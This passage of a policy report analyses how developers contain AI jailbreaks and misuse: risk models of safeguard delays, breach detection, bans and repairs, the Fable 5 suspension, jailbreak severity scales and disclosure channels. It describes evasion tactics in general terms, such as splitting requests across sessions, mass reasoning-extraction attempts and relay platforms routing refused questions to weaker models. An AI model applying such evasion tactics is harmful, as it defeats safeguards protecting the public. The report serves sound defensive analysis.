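Here f(t) describes how many attempts last for a time t, and p(t) is the chance that such an attempt succeeds. If a novice can use the answers to Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them. Clymer and colleagues assume that safeguards delay the chance of success but don't change it. Safeguards reduce risk because some people give up during the delay. Finally, the developer subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

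In an invented example, 100 people a year attempt an attack that would do $10 million of damage. Those who persist long enough have a 10 percent chance of success. People give up at a steady rate and last 30 days on average. The attack takes 120 days without AI and 30 with an unguarded model. If the model has safeguards, getting past them adds 60 days.

| Situation | Days needed | Share who persist that long | Expected damage per year |
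|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 120 | 1.8% | $1.8 million |
| Model without safeguards | 30 | 37% | $37 million |
| Model with safeguards | 90 | 5.0% | $5.0 million |

The model adds about $35 million of damage a year without safeguards and about $3 million with them. At first, every 21 days of extra work for attackers halves the total damage. But once getting past the safeguards takes more than 90 days, the model no longer saves attackers any time. They do better without it, so making the safeguards harder to defeat prevents no further harm from them.

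A short delay reduces expected damage very little in this example. GAO's investigators needed less than 12 hours, or a day and a half of work, to get past the safeguards and obtain their information. If that delay had been the only obstacle, expected damage would have fallen from $37 million to $35 million. Professional investigators may be faster than novices, but they would have to be many times faster to change the conclusion.

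Red-team testing supplies one of the model's inputs, E(r), and expert judgement supplies the rest. The number of attackers and the damage per success cancel out when a developer compares layers, but attackers' persistence doesn't, because it determines how much an extra day of delay is worth. A developer that spends heavily on measuring E(r) but guesses at persistence will still have a rough estimate.

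The argument also assumes that the red team is at least as skilled as the average novice attacker, with similar resources and strong incentives, and that attempts are independent. The independence assumption fails when someone publishes a universal jailbreak, because E(r) then drops to almost nothing for everyone at once.

Clymer and colleagues allow for this in two ways. Their developer keeps the red team working after release, and the team can search the internet and black markets for tricks. The developer also simulates a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. In their example, risk takes three months to exceed the limit because novices need time to carry out an attack. The developer promises to respond within one month.

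This depends on harm happening slowly. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too long if an attacker could cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such cases for future work. Their simulation also assumes that news of a jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers, which seems optimistic. They call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and it is most useful for showing which of those parameters matters most in a particular case.

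### Attackers who go to another developer

In reality, people who can't get past one company's safeguards can try another company's model, and FAR.AI's results suggest that some of those models' safeguards would be easy to get past. The invented example leaves out this option, so people who can't get past the safeguards have to work without AI.

Suppose a rival's model is equally capable and its safeguards take two days to get past. Everyone the first developer turns away can now finish in 32 days. If they all switch, society gains only two days' delay, even though the first developer's safeguards are thirty times as hard to defeat as the rival's. Expected damage then falls only to $34 million, compared with $5 million without the rival.

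Expected damage is lower if the rival's model is less capable. If an attack takes 60 days with that model, plus the same two days to get past its safeguards, expected damage falls to about $13 million. Strong safeguards therefore help most on the most capable model, and they help less whenever a poorly guarded competitor catches up.

Some attackers won't switch models, either because they don't know which is easiest to break or because they give up after a few refusals. If half of them switch to the equally capable rival, expected damage is about $20 million. Timm and colleagues say only that attackers could shop around, and don't estimate how many do.

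Timm and colleagues' own work provides a small example, though. They wanted AI models to rate how harmful their test requests were, but the companies' closed models often refused, so they used open-weight ones. They also used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from China, to write most of the requests and produce sample answers. Graders then checked whether the tested models' answers contained the harmful content in those samples. Much of what counted as a breach was therefore information that a model anyone can download had already provided. Timm and colleagues did not measure how much capability an attacker would gain from the answers, and for some requests it may have been very little.

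A developer with strong safeguards might therefore prevent more harm by helping its competitors than by halving its own breaches again. FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard with the test results as one attempt to raise the weakest safeguards. It requires that nobody can reliably obtain dangerous help with readily available attacks like those in the test. Meeting the standard doesn't show that a model is secure, but Timm and colleagues say that any leading developer could meet it with methods that others have already published and put into use. Anthropic, for example, has published an account of its classifiers, and their expense, at 1 percent of computing costs, is no longer much of a reason to go without them.

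## What can a developer still do after a breach?

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two best-guarded models, but the next attacker may still find one. The developer's options then depend largely on what it has prepared. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) takes the procedures that computer-security teams follow after a break-in and adapts them to AI models that a developer hosts. The responses range from blocking one user to shutting down the model.

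Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how some of these responses work in practice. It covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and illicit distillation. Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, so they show what containment can achieve but not how often it succeeds.

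### Noticing a breach and confirming it

A developer may notice a breach through its own monitoring or hear about it from users, outside testers, journalists or other companies. To monitor for breaches, it has to store logs and decide in advance which patterns should raise an alarm. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) says every later response depends on these alarm thresholds and on continuous logging.

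The main cost is staff. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a security operations centre, a team that typically works around the clock. Keeping even one analyst on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people. Automated alarms reduce how much the analysts have to read but don't replace them. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic used both automated safeguards and human investigations to find 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity. That figure excludes banned accounts for which Anthropic had too little detail to assess the attackers' techniques.

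Someone then has to check whether the alarm is real, because it may be a mistake or come from approved work such as a penetration test. The conversation alone is often not enough to tell. For example, Anthropic relied on public sources and data from other platforms to find out what happened to propaganda after Claude generated it.

A developer could ban every account that triggers an alarm without checking it first, but bans, like refusals, might fall mostly on innocent people. Suppose that 100 of a million accounts belong to people who are misusing the model, and that the alarm catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one innocent account in 1,000. It would flag about 1,000 innocent accounts, or 11 for every guilty one it catches. At half an hour each, checking all 1,090 flagged accounts would take one person about 14 weeks.

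A wrongful ban usually harms a user more than a wrong refusal does, because he loses access to everything, perhaps including software that his business depends on. Case studies of successful investigations can't show how often wrongful bans happen, so a developer needs to have staff hear appeals and to count how many succeed.

The owner of a misused account may be innocent. One politically motivated hacker in Anthropic's report worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use someone's paid account. His requests were mixed in with those of the rightful owners. Closing such an account would stop the hacker but also cut off his victim. Cancelling the key and issuing a new one does less damage if the developer can reach the customer quickly.

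### Stopping the user

A developer can also take milder measures than a ban. When Anthropic sees signs of certain kinds of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, it can require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. An innocent user then spends a little time on verification instead of losing the account. Some attackers will still pass. One criminal group in the report used bots to get through identity checks on exchanges and marketplaces.

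Bans can fail too. Operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned them, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool of accounts. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind such accounts so it can ban them together.

That investigation takes time, and the misuse may continue in the meantime. O'Brien and colleagues point out that letting an attacker believe nobody has noticed him can help investigators learn who he is and how he gets in. In an earlier espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, but banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations along the way.

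Whether to wait depends on what the attacker could do in the meantime. Watching a network of fake news sites does little harm if it has no readers yet, but waiting could be disastrous when someone is collecting the last steps of a weapon design.

### Repairing the safeguard and searching the records

To repair the safeguard, a developer needs examples of the attack, people who can retrain the classifier, and a set of harmless requests to check that the new version doesn't block too much. Anthropic's repairs in 2025 took from a day to several months, so a developer may also need a stopgap.

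O'Brien and colleagues list several options. The developer can limit how many requests each user sends, reduce how much of the earlier conversation the model considers, or switch off its access to other software. In one of their fictional cases, agents built on a company's model steal trade secrets and help to destabilise a small country. The company limits requests per hour for everyone except customers on a list drawn up beforehand, such as emergency services, and lifts the limit several months later. Such a stopgap is quick, but it mainly inconveniences harmless users.

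Attackers also look for ways around a repair. One AI lab sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting the model's reasoning. Most failed, but the lab used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A developer that blocks only the exact wording it has seen will probably have to repair the same weakness again. It should have its red team try variations before lifting the stopgap.

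Once the developer knows what a technique looks like, it can search stored conversations for earlier uses, since the person who set off the alarm may not have been the first. The developer needs records that go back far enough and tools that can search for a technique as well as for particular words. The search takes analysts' time, reduces users' privacy, and misses customers who are exempt from storage. One platform in Anthropic's report used a service with no data retention to hide its content.

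A search may also find activity that nobody can classify with confidence. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it called adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for both beneficial and harmful use. A CNN story carried by Scripps News described all 35 as potentially concerning, which goes further than Anthropic did.

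Intent was uncertain even in the five biology cases that Anthropic described in detail. The people involved were working scientists, and the company did not claim that they meant harm. A scientist may not know whether his work serves a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive.

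A developer can act without settling that question if the user has broken a simpler rule. In two of the five cases, Anthropic banned the accounts for using Claude from regions where the company doesn't offer its services. A rule about location is easier to enforce than one about intentions, but it doesn't help when an equally worrying researcher works in a permitted country.

### Warning others and restricting the model

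A company that discovers misuse can warn others so that they can protect themselves too. Anthropic found a network of fake grassroots posts in Kenya after OpenAI passed on a tip about people who had returned to its platform. A tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, led to an account used to produce Russian propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic.

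Sharing information with other developers matters most when an attacker uses several companies' models. The operators of a fake dating service used Claude to write to at least 25,000 people in two weeks, while other companies' models handled pictures and suggested replies for the service's human workers. If only one company had closed the operators' accounts, they would have had to replace just one part of their business.

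O'Brien and colleagues propose alerting authorities and industry partners at the start of the response, before the search of the records is complete. The developer needs to know whom to call and what the law, including competition law, allows it to share. An early warning is also more likely to be wrong, and a false accusation can do more damage than a mistaken ban. Anthropic did not publicly name the institutions or countries in its biology cases because identifying the scientists or their laboratories could expose them to harm.

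If bans and repairs are too slow, the developer can restrict the model. It can limit access to approved customers, move everyone else to an older model, or withdraw the model completely. Withdrawal can break products that other companies have built on the model and, in some industries, endanger lives. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree with these companies in advance on substitutes, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and to include the right to restrict access in their contracts.

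The developer also has to decide who can order a restriction. O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota's factories, where any worker on a production line can pull a cord to stop the line. Giving many people that power saves time in an emergency but makes unnecessary shutdowns more likely.

### How much a day is worth

In a hypothetical case, people use a jailbreak 20 times a day. The developer notices after 10 days and needs another 4 to repair the safeguard, so the jailbreak works for 14 days and is used 280 times. Halving the time to notice would reduce this to 9 days and 180 uses, while halving the repair time would reduce it to 12 days and 240 uses.

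Cutting a day from either stage prevents 20 uses, so noticing offers the larger saving here only because it takes longer. Unlike pass probabilities, which multiply, these delays add together, so the developer should compare how many days a unit of effort saves at each stage. A developer that notices a jailbreak within a day but needs two months to repair the safeguard should put most of its effort into repairs and stopgaps.

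The comparison changes if the developer can reduce use before the repair is ready. Suppose it can ban the accounts responsible for three quarters of the uses as soon as it notices the jailbreak. Noticing a day earlier still prevents 20 uses, but finishing the repair a day earlier prevents only 5. The table also includes a jailbreak whose use starts at 20 a day and doubles every five days as it spreads.

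| Days to notice / repair | Steady use | Steady use, with bans after notice | Use doubles every five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 4 | 280 | 220 | about 860 |
| 5 / 4 | 180 | 120 | about 360 |
| 10 / 2 | 240 | 210 | about 620 |

When a jailbreak spreads, the most damage happens in the last days. In the final column, it is used about 20 times on the first day and about 130 times on the fourteenth. This growth makes speed more valuable at both stages and is a good reason to watch the forums where people trade jailbreaks.

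We can use these figures to estimate r, the share of harm that the developer averts after noticing a breach. If the steady jailbreak would otherwise have worked for 100 days, until a new model replaced the old one, it would have allowed 2,000 uses. Stopping it after 280 prevents 86 percent of them. But r is 0.86 only if every use does equal harm and the people who have already used the jailbreak do no further harm with what they got.

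### Harm that continues without the model

Suppose a hacker needs a model's help to rob one company every three days and plans to continue for a month. A developer that stops him on day 10 prevents about two thirds of the thefts. If another attacker needs only five answers and gets them all on the first day, stopping him on day 10 is too late to withhold any of them.

For this reason, O'Brien and colleagues want an automatic filter to block instructions for designing a new pathogen before they reach the user. They consider the theft of model weights just as irreversible. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* recommends measures that limit harm or respond to it wherever these are sufficient, because they interfere less with beneficial use. It allows for blunter limits on what a model can do when the possible harm is severe.

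Cyber operations seem well suited to containment because they can last for weeks, but individual thefts may take only hours. Anthropic describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One attacker used a stolen API key for roughly three weeks. In another break-in, an attacker went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A third took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours.

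Closing these accounts after a day would have protected many of the campaign's later victims but not the first. A company can replace stolen passwords and tokens if someone warns it in time, but it can't make its customers' stolen records secret again.

The clearest success in Anthropic's report was catching an operation at the pilot stage. In June 2026 the company banned an account whose operators were building a commercial surveillance system to sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by location and political views. Anthropic found no evidence that they had used the system's later stages against real targets, but they had already created more than 255 fake online identities and could continue with other tools.

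One consultant used Claude to build a system for Mali's intelligence service that could monitor about 25 million SIM cards. The system ran on the service's own computers with a local AI model, so Anthropic's ban stopped further development with Claude but did not affect the system that was already working.

A weapons group in northern Yemen also needed Claude less by the time Anthropic banned the group. Anthropic found it through an internal investigation into suspected weapons development. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked many of the group's requests, but members had split their work across sessions and hidden its purpose. They wrote guidance software with Claude and test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours they asked Claude why. The ban ended Claude's help, but the group had already built simulation software that worked offline without Claude.

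The biology cases show how prevention can limit the harm when a breach is detected late. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a researcher who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on the stronger models had confined this work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic counts among its weakest. The company judged that these models had mostly provided clerical help with data analysis and study design. An unguarded model as capable as Fable 5 could have helped him much more in that time.

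Also in May, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic investigated even though the block had worked, and discovered a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude. It banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and told other affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator was back within days, and within weeks he was developing the platform under new identities. The platform sent more permissive models the biology questions that Claude would refuse.

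The ban caused only a few days' delay, although the investigation gave other companies a chance to act. The case also shows that a blocked attempt can be a useful warning. A developer that kept records only of breaches would have missed the platform.

Only one case in the report, an instance of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Strong safeguards may explain this, but so may limited access, since Fable 5 became available only in June, late in the period, and Mythos 5 went to a small group. The distillation campaigns offer more direct evidence of the safeguards' effect. Employees of Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. A developer that keeps older models on sale should expect some attackers to switch to them,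 and should monitor those models for such attempts.

Once someone has the answers he needs, the developer's best remaining option is to help others stop him. A novice still needs time to carry out a plan, and the police can use that time if they know who he is. For this kind of harm, verifying users' identities and having a contact who will act on a report may help more than banning users faster.

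### Two early cases for containment

In *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, Greenblatt and Shlegeris (2024) asked how a company could prevent the worst misuse of a hosted model that it couldn't train to refuse reliably. People could trick the models of the time into doing almost anything, and ten years of research on such attacks had brought only slow progress. Greenblatt and Shlegeris thought a company could still manage the danger by other means, and that bioterrorism and cybercrime called for different measures because AI plays a different role in each.

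Safeguards have since improved faster than that history suggested, at least in a few domains on a few models. But Anthropic's experience supports the search for other measures. Anthropic concludes in its report that classifiers alone are not enough to guard a model's advanced biological abilities. It now thinks it can offer such abilities safely only through programmes for trusted users, and it wants records stored so that it can identify misuse.

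A reader of *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* objected that attackers could use open-weight models instead. The reply was that the argument covered only models a company serves to its customers, and that the hope was to prevent the release of dangerous open-weight ones. Developers have kept releasing capable open-weight models, and some attackers now run models on their own machines alongside hosted ones. A China-based researcher in Anthropic's report used a model on his own machine alongside Claude while building software to select air-defence targets, and he still had that model after he was banned from Claude.

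O'Brien and colleagues limited their proposal to hosted models for the same reason. One of their fictional cases shows how open models can also undermine a hosted one. Someone leaks the weights of a powerful model, and people use it to invent attacks on a rival developer's filters faster than the developer can repair them. The developer considers keeping its model available only to approved customers but decides that attackers could break into their accounts. It withdraws the model, obtains a copy of the leaked one and trains its defences against it before restoring service.

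Developers have since adopted several measures that O'Brien and colleagues recommended, including lists of approved users and weaker models to fall back on. It is less certain whether a company would voluntarily withdraw an important model. O'Brien and colleagues expected this to become harder as more customers depended on a model. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but neither had been available long enough for many businesses to rely on it. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 after a government order, so the suspension doesn't show what the company would have done without one.

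## How strong a response does a given breach deserve?

Three days after Fable 5 launched, it was ordered offline over a breach that Anthropic thought was minor. The company later complained that there was no agreed standard for which jailbreaks developers should fix first or when governments should step in.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, after its own staff and outside red teams had tested the safeguards. Shortly afterwards, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed them. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots as evidence and claimed to have obtained useful answers on subjects including hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. In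 its view, Pliny had got the model to stop refusing but had not defeated the classifiers, which run separately.

Anthropic therefore denied that this was a jailbreak. As this report uses the term, a trick that gets past refusal training is a jailbreak even if it leads to no breach, so the dispute was partly about what the word means. A grade meaning "real, but no gain to an attacker" would have expressed Anthropic's judgement more clearly.

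Another report had far greater consequences. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the report and, on June 12, ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. According to *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access Following US Export* (2026), the order cited national security authorities and covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

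Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. With such a check, it could have kept serving its American customers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need such controls. The controls would burden every user constantly for a rare emergency, but without them the only available response may be a complete shutdown.

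The suspension also cut off defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws. The government approved the model's return to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 was available again on July 1, 19 days after the order.

In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a classifier to recognise the reported technique. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The second claim matters as much as the first, because a persistent attacker could keep trying until something got through. The 99 percent figure applies only to the technique Amazon reported, not to variations on it.

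### Whether it was serious

Anthropic argues that the breach was minor because other models could provide the same help. It found that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, spotted the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weakest. Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout the suspension, so if these findings are right, the order did very little to keep this particular help from attackers.

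However, the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5, and their technique might be able to get more. A prompt that makes a model look for easy flaws might also make it look for difficult ones. Anthropic says the unguarded version of this model finds and exploits flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. A government that had just learned of a way around the safeguards had some reason to assume the worst until someone had tested what the technique could do.

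That reason weakened over time. Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon and reported that the technique had exposed none of the model's unique hacking abilities. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a serious hole, so this second finding doesn't settle the matter. Overall, the evidence suggests that a short pause was defensible and that 19 days was too long, though most of it comes from Anthropic, whose product was offline.

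### Anthropic's draft scale

In early July, Anthropic published a draft of a scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to grade jailbreaks in cybersecurity. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), with low, medium and high in between.

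A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. The top score is for output that matches an expert's or greatly speeds up an expert's work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that mixes real flaws with false ones scores lower, because the attacker needs expertise to tell them apart.
- **Breadth** is how many targets and kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
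- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. This concerns skill at using language models, so a jailbreak can give experts a great deal and still be hard to operate.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that a trusted researcher keeps confidential gets zero.

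The grader adds the four scores to get a level. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If "several" means five, one critical jailbreak is as serious as 125 low ones, and a team that fixed 100 low ones before a critical one would have used its time badly.

Adding scores is a reasonable method on a scale like this. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

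log(a × b × c × d) = log a + log b + log c + log d

If each point multiplies the danger by some factor, adding points multiplies the underlying quantities, much as the formula for expected harm does. The match is loose, because Anthropic calls its scale logarithmic only "in spirit", and it breaks down when capability gain is zero. A jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new should get the lowest grade no matter how public and easy it is, but under simple addition its other three scores would still count. Anthropic therefore adds a separate rule that if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0.

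Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is CJS-4. A jailbreak that produces a database attack of the sort found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and it had found the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been well above zero, so the grader would have scored the other three axes and arrived at a serious level. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same output today would have zero capability gain and be graded CJS-0.

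A jailbreak's grade can therefore go out of date before the jailbreak is fixed. If a rival releases a model that gives the same help to anyone who asks, the fix becomes less urgent. A grade can also become too low, because an old technique that still works on a new model may unlock abilities the previous model didn't have. The technique therefore needs a new grade at each release.

Grading breaches against a moving baseline can fail when the same jailbreak works on two companies' models and no other tool offers the same help. If each company compares its jailbroken model with the other's, each can truthfully say that its own breach adds nothing. Both then grade the breach zero and neither hurries to fix it, although the help would disappear if both did. The grader should therefore compare a jailbroken model with what other tools provide without a jailbreak, or the companies should grade shared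 jailbreaks together.

Once the grader has added the scores, Anthropic allows the level to go up but never down. It might go up because one output is dangerous enough by itself (such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software), because no repair is possible soon, or because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another. This rule prevents a developer from lowering a grade after the scoring, but not from scoring too low in the first place. A zero on the first axis, capability gain, makes the other three irrelevant, so outsiders checking a developer's grades should look most closely at how it measured that gain.

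If the scale had existed in June, Amazon's finding would apparently have been rated CJS-0, based on Anthropic's evidence. The government might have disputed that rating, but it would at least have had a specific claim to test.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is also limited to cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes it as strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. Anthropic helped found the Forum, but Tom's Hardware had no confirmation that Anthropic was involved in the framework.

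The Forum also uses four axes, each scored from 0 to 3. The first two in the table make up severity, and the last two make up likelihood.

| Axis | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models or tools | Attacks about as capable as those of the same model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack, without redesign |
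| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer the model | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The severity and likelihood scores add up to a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling on that rating, so a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new can't be rated high just because it is easy to find, and one that gives them a great deal can't be rated very low just because it is hard to use. Anthropic's draft applies the ceiling only when the gain is zero. Because it adds the scores, a jailbreak that offers a small gain but is public, simple and broad could get a fairly high rating, while the Forum's ceiling should keep the rating lower.

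Tom's Hardware uses denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops working, as an example of a zero. People can already buy such attacks on the black market, so a jailbroken model that carries one out adds nothing unless it does the job better. The Forum stresses that a zero means the developer can deal with the jailbreak through its ordinary policies and security processes, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

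According to Tom's Hardware, the Forum's top score for capability gain depends on how much of the model's own ability the jailbreak releases, while Anthropic's top score depends on how useful the output is to an expert. These criteria are nearly equivalent for a model as capable as Mythos 5. But a complete jailbreak of a mediocre model might get a 3 on the Forum's scale even though it helps no expert. A developer using only that score could then repair it before a partial jailbreak of a much more dangerous model.

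This could still change, because the Forum is taking comments on the framework until December 21. It advises against relying on the framework until then. Kumari adds in *Explained* that the Forum will test it against different jailbreaks.

Both scales grade a technique, but a breach is a particular person's use of one. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends on its consequences, such as access to someone's data, and not on the jailbreak technique alone. A narrow jailbreak may be an emergency if the person using it is already inside a hospital's network, while one graded critical may have done no harm yet if only the researcher who reported it has used it. The developer should use the grade to decide how fast to repair the safeguard, and should decide how fast to stop the user and warn any victims based on what the user has done.

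### What a wrong grade costs

Some invented figures show why a breach's severity grade matters. Suppose a low-level jailbreak does $1,000 of damage a day and a high-level one does $25,000. An ordinary repair takes 30 days and an urgent one takes 3. The urgent repair costs an extra $100,000 because it pulls staff from other work and a hastily trained classifier blocks more harmless requests.

An urgent repair prevents 27 days of damage, which is $675,000 for the high-level jailbreak and $27,000 for the low-level one. A developer loses $73,000 by treating the low-level jailbreak as high-level, and $575,000, almost eight times as much, by treating the high-level one as low-level. If it can't tell which it is facing, it should treat the repair as urgent when the chance of a high-level jailbreak is more than about 11 percent. This asymmetry is a good argument for Anthropic's rule that a grade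 can only go up.

The same argument doesn't extend to withdrawing the model. If withdrawal costs customers and the developer $5 million a day, it isn't justified for either of these jailbreaks, though it would be for a 2 percent chance of damage of $500 million a day. The dispute over Fable 5 was essentially about whether any such chance existed, which a comparison of typical outputs can't easily rule out. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is already using to cripple a power grid or banks, Anthropic promises to begin preliminary measures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

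Grading too high also delays other repairs. Suppose that one team has two jailbreaks to fix and can work on only one at a time. The first does damage h₁ per day and takes t₁ days to repair, and the second does h₂ and takes t₂. Starting with the first makes the second wait t₁ days, at a cost of h₂t₁. The opposite order costs h₁t₂. The team should start with the first if

h₁ / t₁ > h₂ / t₂

This rule sometimes puts a less damaging jailbreak ahead of a more damaging one. If one does $50,000 of damage a day and takes 20 days to repair, and another does $10,000 a day and takes 2, the team should fix the smaller one first, because total damage is then $1.12 million instead of $1.22 million.

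Anthropic raises a jailbreak's level if it will take a long time to repair. That makes sense for deciding which jailbreaks need a stopgap, since the damage will last longer. But a developer that also used the level to order its repairs would put slow repairs ahead of quick ones that prevent more damage per day of work. It should record the expected repair time separately.

### Reports that don't reach the developer

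Developers can't judge the severity of jailbreaks they haven't heard of, and the people best able to report them often have no good way to do so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe this problem from experience in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Both have found universal jailbreaks or supervised others who did, and Gleave runs FAR.AI. They would benefit from better treatment of people who find jailbreaks, but the facts they give are specific.

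In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak. He included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google relies on buttons inside its products that let users mark an answer as unsafe but not describe the method that produced it.

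OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers for jailbreaks that get their models to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A researcher has to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company then grades the finding by criteria the researcher can't see. The agreements have no end date. They also don't clearly allow a researcher to tell a second company that the same jailbreak works on its model, so one company may fix a weakness that remains in another's model.

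Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers have a motive to grade breaches low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. A developer may also prefer not to acknowledge a report at all. Legal scholars have warned that a record of known risks could later help victims prove negligence.

Poor reporting channels can make a jailbreak more severe. A technique scores zero for discoverability on Anthropic's scale while a trusted researcher keeps it confidential. If the researcher gives up on the developer and posts it on X, as many do, it immediately gets the full score, and the developer has to urgently make a repair that could have been routine. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, some people may sell their jailbreaks on the black market.

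Outside reports also add to what formal tests find. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 fixed attacks was a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention one that got the same model to help with cyberattacks.

After the suspension, Anthropic opened a different kind of channel for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without a non-disclosure agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure, since Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons remains closed. A better reason for some of the difference is that a published weapon recipe does lasting harm even after the safeguard is repaired. Barton-Cooper and Gleave allow for this by proposing that researchers keep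 prompts and harmful answers secret, but be free to alert governments and other affected developers before a repair and to describe their work in general terms afterwards.

Google objects that a reporting programme is unsuitable for jailbreaks because repairing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave answer that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's experience supports both positions, since its repairs have taken anywhere from a day to several months. But slow repairs are a reason for developers to hear about weaknesses sooner, because they can use a stopgap in the meantime.

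In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to receive reports, grade them by one standard, and notify every affected company at once under a temporary embargo. The CERT Coordination Center has played a similar role in software security since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI models into the center's process, though it depends on developers choosing to respond. The Frontier Model Forum already runs an exchange of information about threats, but the Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* lists only six member firms, which do not include SpaceXAI.

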